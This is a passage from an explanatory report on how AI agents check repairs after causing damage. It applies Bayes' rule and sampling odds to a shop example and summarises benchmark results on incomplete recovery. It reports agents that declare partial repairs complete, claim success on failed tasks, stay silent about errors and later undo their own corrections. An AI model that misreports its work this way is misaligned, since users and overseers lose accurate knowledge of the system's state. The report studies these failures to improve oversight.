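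Some incomplete repairs also look identical to complete ones through an agent's tools. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) states that if two different histories of a system look the same to the agent, and no next step is safe after both, then no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice. In the shop, an agent that can read only the tier table sees the same 1,200 rows whether or not the mailing program has sent 212 emails. A stronger model might guess better, but only the mail server's log would show whether the program sent them.

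### Coverage, independence and persistence

*Coverage* is the share of the possibly affected state that a check examines. Suppose the agent compares all 1,200 tiers with a reliable record and finds no errors. It has covered the whole tier table but none of the cached copies, the emails or the 09:45 report. To judge coverage, the agent needs a list of the places damage could have reached. A list built only from its own commands would leave out the mailing program's emails.

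Extra checks raise coverage only if they test something the earlier checks did not. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a document service and a set of tests for it. The service correctly tied certain request identifiers to the user, but no test checked this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the identifiers to the login session instead, the service still passed all the agent's tests. A separate verifier caught the fault. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls a related habit "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to grade other agents' work, and some programs contained rules that the task did not justify. In eight of 16 cases, the agent tried its program only on solutions that the unjustified rule already allowed, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the rule.

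An *independent check* does not rely on the data or assumptions behind the repair. The shop agent's comparison with the snapshot is not independent, because the restored tiers came from that snapshot. All 1,200 tiers match it, although 37 are wrong. The comparison could show that the copying stopped halfway, but not that the snapshot was out of date.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice than shared data. If the agent uses the same query to list affected customers for both the repair and the check, and the query misses some customers, both will skip them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials in which agents wrote engineering simulations that failed an outside test. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent's reference calculations shared an untested assumption or an error with the program under test. Other agents treated general properties as proof that the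 program was correct. In the shop, that would be like confirming that the table has 1,200 rows and that every tier is bronze, silver or gold.

Starting a fresh conversation with the same model does not make a check fully independent either. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the paper found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of others. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can still check its own work usefully if it focuses on one claim at a time and looks up evidence it had not used before, although shared blind spots can persist. So for a repair, a new source of evidence probably matters more than a new checker. The same agent reading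 the order history is likely to learn more about Ben's tier than a second agent rereading the snapshot.

*Persistence* is whether a repair still holds after time passes, the system restarts or people use it again. Suppose an agent corrects a wrong discount rate in the running website but not in the settings file that the website reads when it starts. A test purchase accurately shows that the website now charges the right price, but it cannot show whether the correction will remain after a restart. When the website restarts that night, it loads the old rate and the error returns.

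### Checking a sample of rows

Suppose the shop also keeps a *change log*, which records the time and cause of each tier change. The agent did not use the log for the repair, so it can now use the log to check independently whether the tiers match the pre-error state. If the agent can search the log by time, it should list every change between 02:00 and 09:40. That list would contain Ben and the other 36, so the agent would not need to sample.

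Sampling becomes useful when each comparison takes effort, for instance because the agent must read through a customer's orders to work out the right tier. If it picks n of the 1,200 rows at random, the probability that all 37 wrong rows escape is

P(miss all) = (1163/1200) × (1162/1199) × … , with n factors.

| Rows in the sample | Chance of missing all 37 errors |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 20% |
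| 100 | 4% |
| 140 | 1% |

An agent that samples 20 rows is slightly more likely than not to find no errors. Sampling 100 is much more likely to reveal that errors exist, but the agent would find only about three of the 37 and would still have to look for the rest.

These odds apply to 37 errors. If only one row were wrong, a sample of 100 would miss it 92% of the time, so a clean sample does not show that the table has no errors. It is evidence that fewer than 34 rows are wrong, because if 34 or more were wrong, the sample would have caught at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

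Knowing where errors are likely can help more than a larger sample. Suppose 150 of the 1,200 customers placed orders between 02:00 and 09:40, and the 37 are among them. A random 20 of those 150 would miss every error only about 0.2% of the time. But this sample relies on orders causing all tier changes. If a staff member had promoted someone outside that group by hand that morning, the agent would never check that customer. A sensible compromise is to check the likely group closely and add a random sample of everyone else.

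### How much a passed check should raise confidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a repair is complete after it passes a check. Let p be the probability before the check, and suppose that the check always passes a complete repair. Let f be the share of incomplete repairs that it also passes. Then

P(complete | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose the probability p that a repair is complete, before any check, is 0.70. This figure is invented; in practice it would come from the agent's record on similar repairs. Out of 1,000 such repairs, 700 are complete and 300 are not. A weak check that passes every complete repair and 60% of incomplete ones passes 700 complete repairs and 180 incomplete ones, so a pass raises the probability to 700/880, or about 0.80. A stronger check that passes only 10% of incomplete repairs passes 30 of them, so a pass raises the probability to 700/730,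 or about 0.96. The agent could write "all checks passed" in both cases, although the repair would be incomplete about one time in five after the weak check and about one time in 24 after the stronger one.

Repeating the same check right away adds almost no evidence. If the comparison with the snapshot passes once, it will pass again a minute later, because neither the rows nor the snapshot has changed. Someone who treated five passes of the weak check as five separate pieces of evidence would calculate a probability of about 0.97, but the right figure is still about 0.80. A second pass the next morning is evidence that the repair has lasted, because by then the cache has expired and the overnight jobs have run.

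Different checks can also share a weakness. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the chance of a wrong pass vary between errors, so that some errors get past nearly every check. Suppose 60 of the 300 incomplete repairs contain damage that none of the agent's checks can reveal. Even if the checks catch the other 240, the probability that a repair is complete after passing them is at most 700/760, or about 0.92. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same kind of limit in legal and archaeological evidence and in the tests for prime numbers used in cryptography. A small chance that the whole procedure is faulty makes high confidence very hard to reach, and a long run of unanimous results can lower confidence because it suggests such a fault.

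Estimating f is the hard part in practice. A quick first test is to run the check before the repair, when it should fail. A check that passes on the damaged state gives the agent no evidence about whether that damage was repaired. Agents seem to skip this step. *FeatureArc* (2026) examined 321 cases, and the coding agent had first run its test on the starting code in only 23 of them. Even a check that fails before the repair can miss some of the damage. The snapshot comparison would have failed at 09:45, when the table was full of wrong tiers, but it cannot find the 37.

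An operator could also plant known damage in a test copy and count how often the check misses it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cautions against relying on artificial errors for this, because a check may reliably catch random faults and still miss the ones its own agent tends to make. The operator should therefore estimate the miss rate from that agent's real mistakes.

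### How reliable agents' own checks are

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured these rates for agents that work through a command line. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, a standard test set. Three language models then read each recorded run, identified when the agent first had a complete solution, and noted what its first round of checks on that solution showed. To see whether those checks were right, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official test.

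Agents ran a check after 99.53% of complete solutions, although the basic instructions did not ask for one. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.43% of wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36% of the errors exposed. When a check found no error, the solution was correct just 51.52% of the time.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions that the check exposed | Correct when the check found no error | Exposed errors that the agent repaired |
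|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Mean of all ten models | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

The small Qwen model exposed a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, yet a Qwen solution with a clean check was less than half as likely to be correct. Bayes' rule explains the difference, because Qwen's first solutions were so often wrong that the minority of errors its checks missed still outnumbered its correct solutions. Applying the same calculation to the ten-model averages gives a probability of about 52%, close to the 51.5% that Luo and colleagues observed. If a repair had a 70% chance of being correct before the check, those average rates would raise it to about 85% after a clean check. This assumes that the rates carry over to repairs, which the experiment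 did not test.

Checking still helped a lot. Average accuracy rose from 31.9% for first complete solutions to 57.3% at the end of the run.

The "detected" errors include some that the agent did not notice at first, because the labelling rules counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task. The repair rate therefore mixes agents that saw a problem and could not fix it with agents that overlooked it. The figures also cover only the first round of checks, so they do not show how reliable the agent's final message is. All ten models used the same simple software for issuing commands. The labels also contain errors. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models were fully right between 77% and 87% of the time. The tasks required agents to build or fix something from a written instruction, and none required an agent to undo damage that it had caused.

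*FeatureArc* comes a little closer to repair, because its agents add features to a program in stages and must work with their earlier mistakes. They include Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than the models in the terminal experiment. When an agent finished a stage with its own test passing, the work passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. That fell to 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. Part of this drop probably reflects difficulty, since hard projects tend to fail repeatedly. But a repair also starts from a state that is already wrong, so pass rates from work without earlier failures probably overstate how often repairs succeed. When *FeatureArc* compared runs on the same stage, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% if the agent's last test passed and 47.9% if it failed. This suggests that the result of the agent's own test barely helps to separate good work from bad.

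### Checking what a tool call did

Agents often learn the result of an action only from the tool's reply, which can be wrong. A request may time out after the server has carried it out, or a tool may report success after doing half the work. Wang tested how much it helps if an agent can check the resulting state directly. He ran each task in pairs with the same model, starting state and fault, but the agent could obtain authoritative evidence of the result in only one run of each pair. Some tool replies wrongly reported success, and others wrongly reported failure.

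Access to the actual state reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points over 144 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.1 to 37.5. In a separate test, the tool completed only part of a task and its reply overstated the result. Access to the state then raised the rate of correct final claims by 51.9 points, though the interval is wide, from 25.9 to 77.8, because the test had only 27 pairs. This smaller test is more relevant because incomplete repairs are typically partial successes.

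The benefit depended heavily on the model. In the main comparison it was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol received the evidence and could use it, but it was already cautious enough to avoid the false claims. An extra check may therefore add little to a careful agent's accuracy, though it could still let the agent report more. Wang injected the faults into small artificial systems, so the figures measure how much verification helps when a reply is misleading, but not how often replies mislead agents in real use.

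What the check looks for matters as much as whether the agent runs one. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give the example of adding an invoice to a table. A check that asks only whether the row exists will pass a row with the wrong amount. Their condition for success is

row exists AND invoice number matches AND amount matches.

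Somebody has to write a condition for each kind of task that specifies what the finished result should contain, because the tool call doesn't include this information. The checker can return "unknown" as well as true or false, which matters in systems where updates take time to appear. An agent that looks too early would see the old value and wrongly conclude that its action had failed.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. After an unclear reply, the agent either retried or first checked whether the action had already taken effect. In one task, it had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, checking first raised the success rate from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate effects from 72% to 20%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of checking,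 because the researchers had instructed the other agent to retry without checking. A test of the final state can also miss residue, since every run with checking counted as a success even though 20% of them contained duplicates.

Their method checks the state only after an unclear reply, so it would miss a repair that a tool left half done but reported as a success. This is the situation in Wang's partial-success test.

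A check can instead use the data the agent has already received. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) recomputed each agent's stated total from the tool results in that run. This caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. Adding a second check, on whether the agent had made every required tool call, raised the share caught to 96%. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the first check alone caught 54% of failures and the two together caught 93%. The tests used small models on simple tasks with clear numerical answers. The method cannot detect a wrong but plausible number in the tool results, because the recomputed total would contain the same number. Dubey concludes that such errors require an outside reference, as Ben's "silver" does.

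Confirming each step does not confirm the whole task either. *RUIBench* (2026) gave robot-controlling agents automatic checks on whether each grasp or placement had worked, and these checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time. With the checks, the share of failed attempts that agents claimed were complete fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but did not make more attempts succeed. In the shop, all 1,200 row updates in the repair succeeded, but the bad update that made the repair necessary had also succeeded, so a successful update does not show that the data is correct.

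A status label can also make an incomplete repair look complete. *InfraBench* (2026) recreates an incident at a university computing centre in which a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry. Some agents stopped when they saw the label "approved", without checking the security key that the label was supposed to summarise. The registry still held the old key, so the cause of the incident remained.

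### When checking can stop

Checks take time and money, and each good one leaves less for the next to find. After the weak check in the earlier example, the repair still has about a 20% chance of being incomplete. Suppose that overlooked damage would cost the shop $1,000, that finding it would save the full amount, and that a new, independent check would catch 90% of what remains. That check has about an 18% chance of finding something, so it is worth up to roughly $184. If it finds nothing, the chance of remaining damage drops to about 2.5%, and another check of the same quality would be worth about $23. Checks are worth more when overlooked damage would be more expensive, so an agent should put more effort into checking after damaging a payroll than after damaging a draft, even if the two repairs look equally sound.

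Inspecting a system is usually safe, but an agent that keeps changing a sound repair can break it. Fu, Drabla and colleagues found in *Incident-Arena* (2026) that further changes after a full fix were associated with lower pass rates. Once the planned checks have passed, an agent with time left should inspect parts of the system it hasn't yet examined and leave the repaired parts alone.

Some checks have to wait. The shop's cache will not be clear until 10:52, and nobody can tell whether the repair survives a restart until the next one happens. An agent that reports at 10:05 can schedule a later check or avoid claiming that the repair will last. The agent cannot do other checks at all, such as finding out whether the marketing manager has already used the bad report.

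Suppose that by 10:05 the agent has compared all 1,200 tiers with the change log, corrected the 37 and compared them again. It can then claim that the tier table matches its state just before the error, assuming the log is accurate. If it has also read the mail server's log, it can say that 212 customers received a wrong announcement. It cannot claim that customers now see the right discount, that nobody paid a wrong price or that Dev has his promotion, because it checked none of those things.

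### The objection that nobody can prove completeness

If agents had to prove that a repair was complete before calling it "fixed", they could never use the word, because there is always another log to read or another person who might have seen the bad data. They would lose a useful word and have to attach the same disclaimer to every repair, however trivial.

Complete proof is usually out of reach, as the objection says, but some claims of repair have better support than others. Sometimes the possible damage is confined to a small, known area. If an agent deletes a line from a private text file, puts it back a second later and confirms that the contents match an earlier copy, it can fairly report "fixed" to anyone who cares only about the text. The way a repair works can also provide evidence. If an agent mistakenly adds 5 loyalty points to every account and then subtracts 5 from the same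 accounts, it can rely on Korth and colleagues' proof about operations that commute instead of checking each balance, provided that nobody spent the extra points.

People can also agree in advance on what counts as complete. For the registry incident, *InfraBench* used a list of 15 checks that included closing the incident record. Strong attempts passed 14 of them, restoring the service but leaving the incident marked as open. No agent set-up closed it in all three of its attempts. An agent that passed all 15 could fairly call the incident resolved by the operator's definition, though the checks cannot rule out every other problem.

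For most repairs, the agent should claim only what its checks support, without waiting for certainty about everything else. The weakness of this rule is that an agent could satisfy it by choosing a claim that is easy to support. "All 1,200 tiers match the 02:00 snapshot" is true and thoroughly checked, but the shop needs to know whether customers have the tiers they earned. The user's purpose therefore has to determine which question the agent investigates.

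## How often agents leave repairs incomplete and report them as done

After an error, an agent can fail to repair the damage, repair only part of it, or misreport the result. To measure misreporting, researchers need both the final state of the system and the agent's claim about it, but many experiments record only the state.

### Errors left in place

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied errors that agents had made themselves. Ten open-weight models attempted tasks in three simulated environments. In tau2-bench, the agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank. In BFCL, it carries out scripted requests that change application data. In AppWorld, it uses personal apps, such as those for payments and music. A program replayed 4,568 of these attempts and flagged changes that departed from the reference solution. The researchers selected 129 errors and saved the state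 of the system and the conversation right after each one.

In a typical case, the agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool returns a success message, so there is no sign of a problem. Twelve models then took over from the saved points, but the two hosted models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not run AppWorld. Each model continued with no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, or a repair plan, for a total of 5,760 runs.

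Dokme and colleagues scored several things separately:

- *Correction*: whether the specific error was gone at the end.
- *Task success*: whether the run passed the environment's original test.
- *Disclosure*: whether the agent told the user about the error, before or after correcting it.
- *False claims*: whether the agent claimed something that had not happened.
- *Closing report*: whether the agent's last messages stated the outcome, and whether they did so accurately.

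To make a *complete recovery*, an agent must correct the error, succeed at the task and avoid damaging protected data. When there is a simulated user, the agent must also achieve the user's goal, follow the company's policy, disclose the error and make no false claims. It does not need to give a closing report.

| Help given | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery | All models: corrected | All models: complete recovery |
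|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did best, recovering completely in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a plan. Most models did no better when they were told that an error existed or even where it was, so failure to notice the error cannot fully explain the incomplete recoveries.

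Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the 129 errors could be fixed and 15 could not. They could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable. On the fixable errors in tau2-bench and BFCL, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan and 32% without one. Across the three environments, 12 of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model.

An agent can complete its task and still leave an error uncorrected. Of the 84 AppWorld runs that passed the original test, 40 left the error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. The shop's agent would do the same if it corrected the 40 tiers it was asked to and left the other 1,160 customers on the wrong tier. It could truthfully report that it had finished the 40 corrections, and the staff would not learn about the rest. The AppWorld runs used only open-weight models, so this rate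 may not apply to the strongest agents.

In most *SecondChance* runs, the agent inherited another model's error. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, took over from weaker models and may have spotted their mistakes more easily than it would spot its own. But an agent that made the error itself might remember its plan better and find the cause sooner. The results show how models handle an error already in their history, and the rates for an agent's own errors could be higher or lower.

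### Changes interrupted halfway

Some damage comes from a change that stopped partway, such as a database update that created a table but did not finish registering it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents recover at different points in a change. The researchers ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a planted fault. They calculated the recovery rate only from pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault, so that a low rate would not merely reflect an inability to do the task.

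Four of the tasks could be interrupted partway through a change. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, attempted them with four recovery methods.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change began | Fault partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% |
| Try again with a key that lets the server ignore repeats | 77.4% | 0% |
| Keep a local log of changes, then try again | 76.7% | 0% |
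| Look at the system first, then decide whether to try again | 76.9% | 25.9% |

All the successes in the last cell came from one task, deploying a cloud service. A query showed that the new service already existed, so the agent skipped creating it and redirected traffic to it. Checking first did not help in the other three tasks. In one, the version-control program Git had left behind a lock file that blocked the next command. In another, the storage system's query did not show a half-finished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again. In the database task, the partly created table did not match the database's own catalogue. An agent needs both to see the unfinished change and to have a way to finish or remove it.

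The software around the models set the recovery methods, so the zeros reflect the limits of those methods as much as those of the models. Four tasks are also too few to estimate how often recovery fails in general. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues scored only the repairs, not what the agents reported about them.

The researchers also tested 12 tasks with a different fault, where the change succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. With simple retries, 66% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs with this fault repeated an effect, such as a charge, and the model recovered in 21% of the runs it could otherwise complete. When every server ignored repeated requests, the two models together recovered in 97%. Changing the servers can therefore prevent much of this damage without a better model.

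### Partial repairs declared complete

*Incident-Arena*, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, records both the agent's repair and its decision that the repair is finished. It has 20 tasks on three business applications that run under continuous traffic. The researchers planted faults and gave each agent an hour to restore normal service. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every task three times at each available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 trials.

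An agent ends its attempt by declaring it complete. Automatic checks then measure speed and errors for three minutes while traffic continues. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to test whether the repair holds, and check whether the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact. The repair must pass all of these checks. To test the checks themselves, Fu and colleagues confirmed that their own reference fix passed on every task and that an agent that did nothing failed.

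In 12 of the tasks, the researchers planted more than one fault. One task combined a wrong database permission with a wrong job queue setting, so users could not delete records and background jobs stopped. An agent that fixed only the permission would see deletions work again, but the jobs would remain stuck.

| Actions taken in tasks with several faults | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reference fix | 964 | 53% |
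| Part of it | 595 | 2.5% |
| None of it | 220 | 0% |

Agents declared 549 of the 595 partial repairs (92%) complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed, so at least 534 of those declarations were wrong.

A declaration is a submission that ends the attempt. It shows that the agent stopped, but an agent could submit while still doubting that its repair was complete. The 92% is therefore strong evidence that agents stop with work left to do, and weaker evidence that they would tell a user "everything is fixed".

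Agents seldom stopped because they ran out of time. In the median run, the agent took its first correct action 3.3 minutes into the hour. Only 325 of the 3,000 trials hit the time or step limit before the agent declared anything. The paper gives two slightly different totals for failed trials, 1,861 and 1,948, but with either total, only about 40% of the repairs that agents declared complete passed. Some of the other 60% restored the service but failed because the agent changed something it was not allowed to change, so the 60% overstates how often the fault remained.

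Nearly a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures were trials that ended before it declared anything, compared with about 5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was therefore less likely to claim success when a repair failed, but it did not admit failure in the trials where it ran out of time.

More reasoning helped only a little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled. The uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

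Human specialists appear to do much better at related work. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a separate set of database faults, of which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% and the best automated system 17.9%. The tasks differ from those in *Incident-Arena*, so the human rate is only a rough guide to what agents could achieve there.

The faults in *Incident-Arena* are planted, so the agent did not cause them, and it starts with a description of the problem. An agent that damages something itself, as the shop's agent did, may first have to discover the damage, but it knows which commands it ran.

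### Full repairs that still fail

Agents in *Incident-Arena* took every action in the reference fix in 1,638 runs, but only 966 (59%) of those runs passed. In 340 of the 672 failures, the agent broke no safety rule, but the service did not perform normally during the three-minute check.

Sometimes the agent had declared the repair done too early, for example while a queue still had a backlog. More often, the fault had already caused damage, such as duplicate or inconsistent records, that the reference actions did not remove in that run. The settings were then correct but the data was still wrong, as when the shop's agent corrects the filter in its update without restoring the tiers that the update overwrote.

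Another 329 of the 672 runs failed a safety check. In 145 of them, the agent had moved a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it had set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Runs passed 69.6% of the time when the agent made no further changes after the full fix, and 53.0% of the time when it did. Part of this gap may be because agents keep working when they can see that something is still wrong.

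Across all tasks, Fu and colleagues counted 782 failures in which a change was in place when the agent said it had finished but did not survive a restart or the next trigger of the fault. This count overlaps with the others because one run can fail in several ways. The checks were hidden from the agents, so an agent may not have realised that its repair had to survive a restart, although anyone who runs a live service would expect it to.

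### Reports after a check that succeeded briefly

Fu and colleagues also built a variant of one task in which no repair could last, because a process outside the agent's reach reintroduced the database fault about once per second. The agent had to report whether the problem was resolved. One model configuration attempted this variant and the ordinary version 17 times each.

On the ordinary version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time. On the variant, it falsely reported "resolved" in 11 runs and reported "unresolved" in six. According to the logs, in each of the 11 runs the agent cleared the fault and tested the database by writing to it, and the write succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. A second test a few seconds later would probably have failed.

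Fu and colleagues describe the 11 false reports as overconfident, rather than as claims by an agent that had seen the fault persist. They also caution that the test is evidence about their checking software, which rejected all 11, and not about agents. This caution is reasonable because the test used one model configuration and one unusual fault, and with 17 runs the 95% confidence interval for the rate of false reports is about 41% to 83%. But the logs show that an agent can make a false report in good faith, after a check that succeeded. A later check could have prevented these reports, but an instruction to be honest would not have.

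### Corrections that agents later undo

An agent can also undo its own repair while it continues with the user's task. In *SecondChance*, agents corrected the error at some point in 84 of the BFCL runs with a repair plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of those 84. They did the same in four of the 58 corrected runs in tau2-bench and one of the 26 in AppWorld. Ten of the 13 BFCL runs came from open-weight models. In all ten, the agent undid the correction through actions the user had not requested, and in only one did it correct the error again.

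Dokme and colleagues also ran a control in which their software made the correction before the agent took over. The agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 runs ended with the error back in place. In those 17 runs, a report of "corrected" written right after the repair would have been true at the time but false by the end. An agent that reports a repair partway through a task therefore needs to check the repair again before its final message.

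### What agents tell the user about an error

Most models in *SecondChance* neither corrected the error nor mentioned it. In the 18 tau2-bench cases with a known fix, GPT-6.1 Sol acknowledged the error to the user in 74% of runs without a repair plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though in two-thirds of these runs the agent was told that a mistake had occurred or where it was.

With a plan, six models told the user about the error in more than 60% of runs, but often did not correct it. The small model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of runs and never corrected it. Qwen3-4B acknowledged it in 67% and corrected it in 17%. The plans reminded agents to involve the user where the policy required it, so the high rates partly reflect instruction-following and do not show that these models would tell the user without a reminder.

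An agent that acknowledges an error without correcting it has failed to repair it, but its report can still be honest. A message such as "I enabled roaming on the wrong line and need to undo it" counts as an acknowledgment, and the user can act on it. If the agent says nothing, the user has no reason to look for the error. The acknowledgment rates come from a language model that had to quote the relevant message, and no human has validated this particular measure.

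The closing reports are in the paper's appendices and cover only a small part of the experiment. Dokme and colleagues sent a run for detailed review only if the agent had corrected the error and the run had passed the automatic checks. They also applied a stricter standard that required the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement before correcting it. Of the 93 complete recoveries that met this standard, 68 ended with an accurate closing report. In the other 25, the repair worked, but the user did not get a clearly accurate account of the outcome at the end. These runs did not necessarily end with false reports, because some agents may have stopped without stating the outcome.

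Agents were also vague about unfinished work. Under the same standard, 64 reviewed runs corrected the error but left the user's request incomplete. The researchers had counted either a statement of what remained or a handover to a human employee as acknowledging this. When they counted only statements in the agent's last message, 30 of the 64 runs no longer qualified. In those runs, the next employee would have known that the case was open but not what still needed doing.

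Outright false claims seem to have been rare in the reviewed runs. Under the main standard, Dokme and colleagues rejected only six of 279 runs for any reason, including false claims, and left 17 undecided. But they reviewed only runs that had corrected the error, not the much larger group in which the error remained and a claim that everything was fine would have been false. *SecondChance* therefore gives no overall rate of false repair reports.

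### False success in customer service

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false claims across failed runs. The runs involved ordinary tasks, such as changing a flight or arranging a refund, not repairs. Advani compared the final state of 9,876 public tau2-bench runs from eight model families with the state each task required, and found 1,730 failures.

A program then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human employee marked an honest failure. Messages that matched both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as unclear. The program's labels matched human labels for 91.5% of 200 sampled messages.

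| Setting | All runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failed runs. As a share of all runs, false success was roughly 10% in the airline and retail settings and 0.4% in telecom. Most runs succeed, so a user can usually trust a confident message from one of these agents. But when a task has failed, the agent is about as likely as not to report success. Repairs may resemble failed tasks more than average ones, because an agent attempts a repair only after something has gone wrong.

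In the telecom setting, the simulated customer can check the service independently, which could discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani makes no causal claim, because only one such setting was available and the 3% is based on 15 runs. Telecom tasks also differ in other ways. For example, agents may hand more of them to a human employee, which the program counts as an honest failure.

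*SecondChance* also used telecom tasks for the 18 cases behind its acknowledgment rates. Without a plan, 11 of the 12 models rarely mentioned the inherited error. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that an agent can avoid falsely claiming success and still not volunteer what went wrong.

False success also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model is trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that its reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. The two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had rates of about 30% to 35%. All eight families are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these rates may not describe current agents.

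Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This figure warrants more caution than the tau2-bench results because the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old. Advani also left out 3,120 runs with no recorded status and two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished. The false-success rate fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest.

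### AI judges and confident closings

Companies often use a language model to read an agent's run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on a sample of tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

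The best score by any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.58 with the message included, and four of the five judges did better without the message. When given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, Sonnet scored 0.63.

To find out why, Advani compared false successes with honest failures. Neither had completed the task, but three judges rated the false successes as more likely to be complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges were apparently responding to the agent's confident wording instead of checking whether it had made the necessary changes. A judge may similarly accept a report that says "all tiers restored" without checking whether they were.

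Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this result is less informative. The judges had to assess whether the agent had completed the task, and the test set contained only false successes and honest failures, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5.

A simple statistical program that learned from word patterns did better on tau2-bench, with a score of about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 when moved between the airline and retail settings. It is useful for deciding which runs a person should examine first, but it does not check the state of the system. The judges, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are old, and confident wording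 may mislead newer ones less.

### Developers' tests of accidental damage

OpenAI tests its models for accidental damage and publishes the results in *system cards*, which describe a model's safety tests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) both have a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data. The GPT-5.5 test measures how well the model does this and preserves changes a user has made. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss, in tests in realistic browsing and professional computer environments.

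These tests measure how often an agent causes damage, which is a separate question from how accurately it reports a repair. The share of tasks that end with a false repair report is

d × i × m,

where d is the chance that the agent causes damage and attempts a repair, i is the chance that such a repair is incomplete, and m is the chance that the agent declares an incomplete repair finished. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks an agent attempts 40 repairs, leaves half of them incomplete and declares 90% of the incomplete ones finished. Users then receive 18 false reports. If a new model causes half as much damage but repairs and reports in the same way, they receive nine. That is a real improvement, but a user who is told that a repair has succeeded has no more reason to believe it than before.

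## Why an unqualified claim of "fixed" does harm

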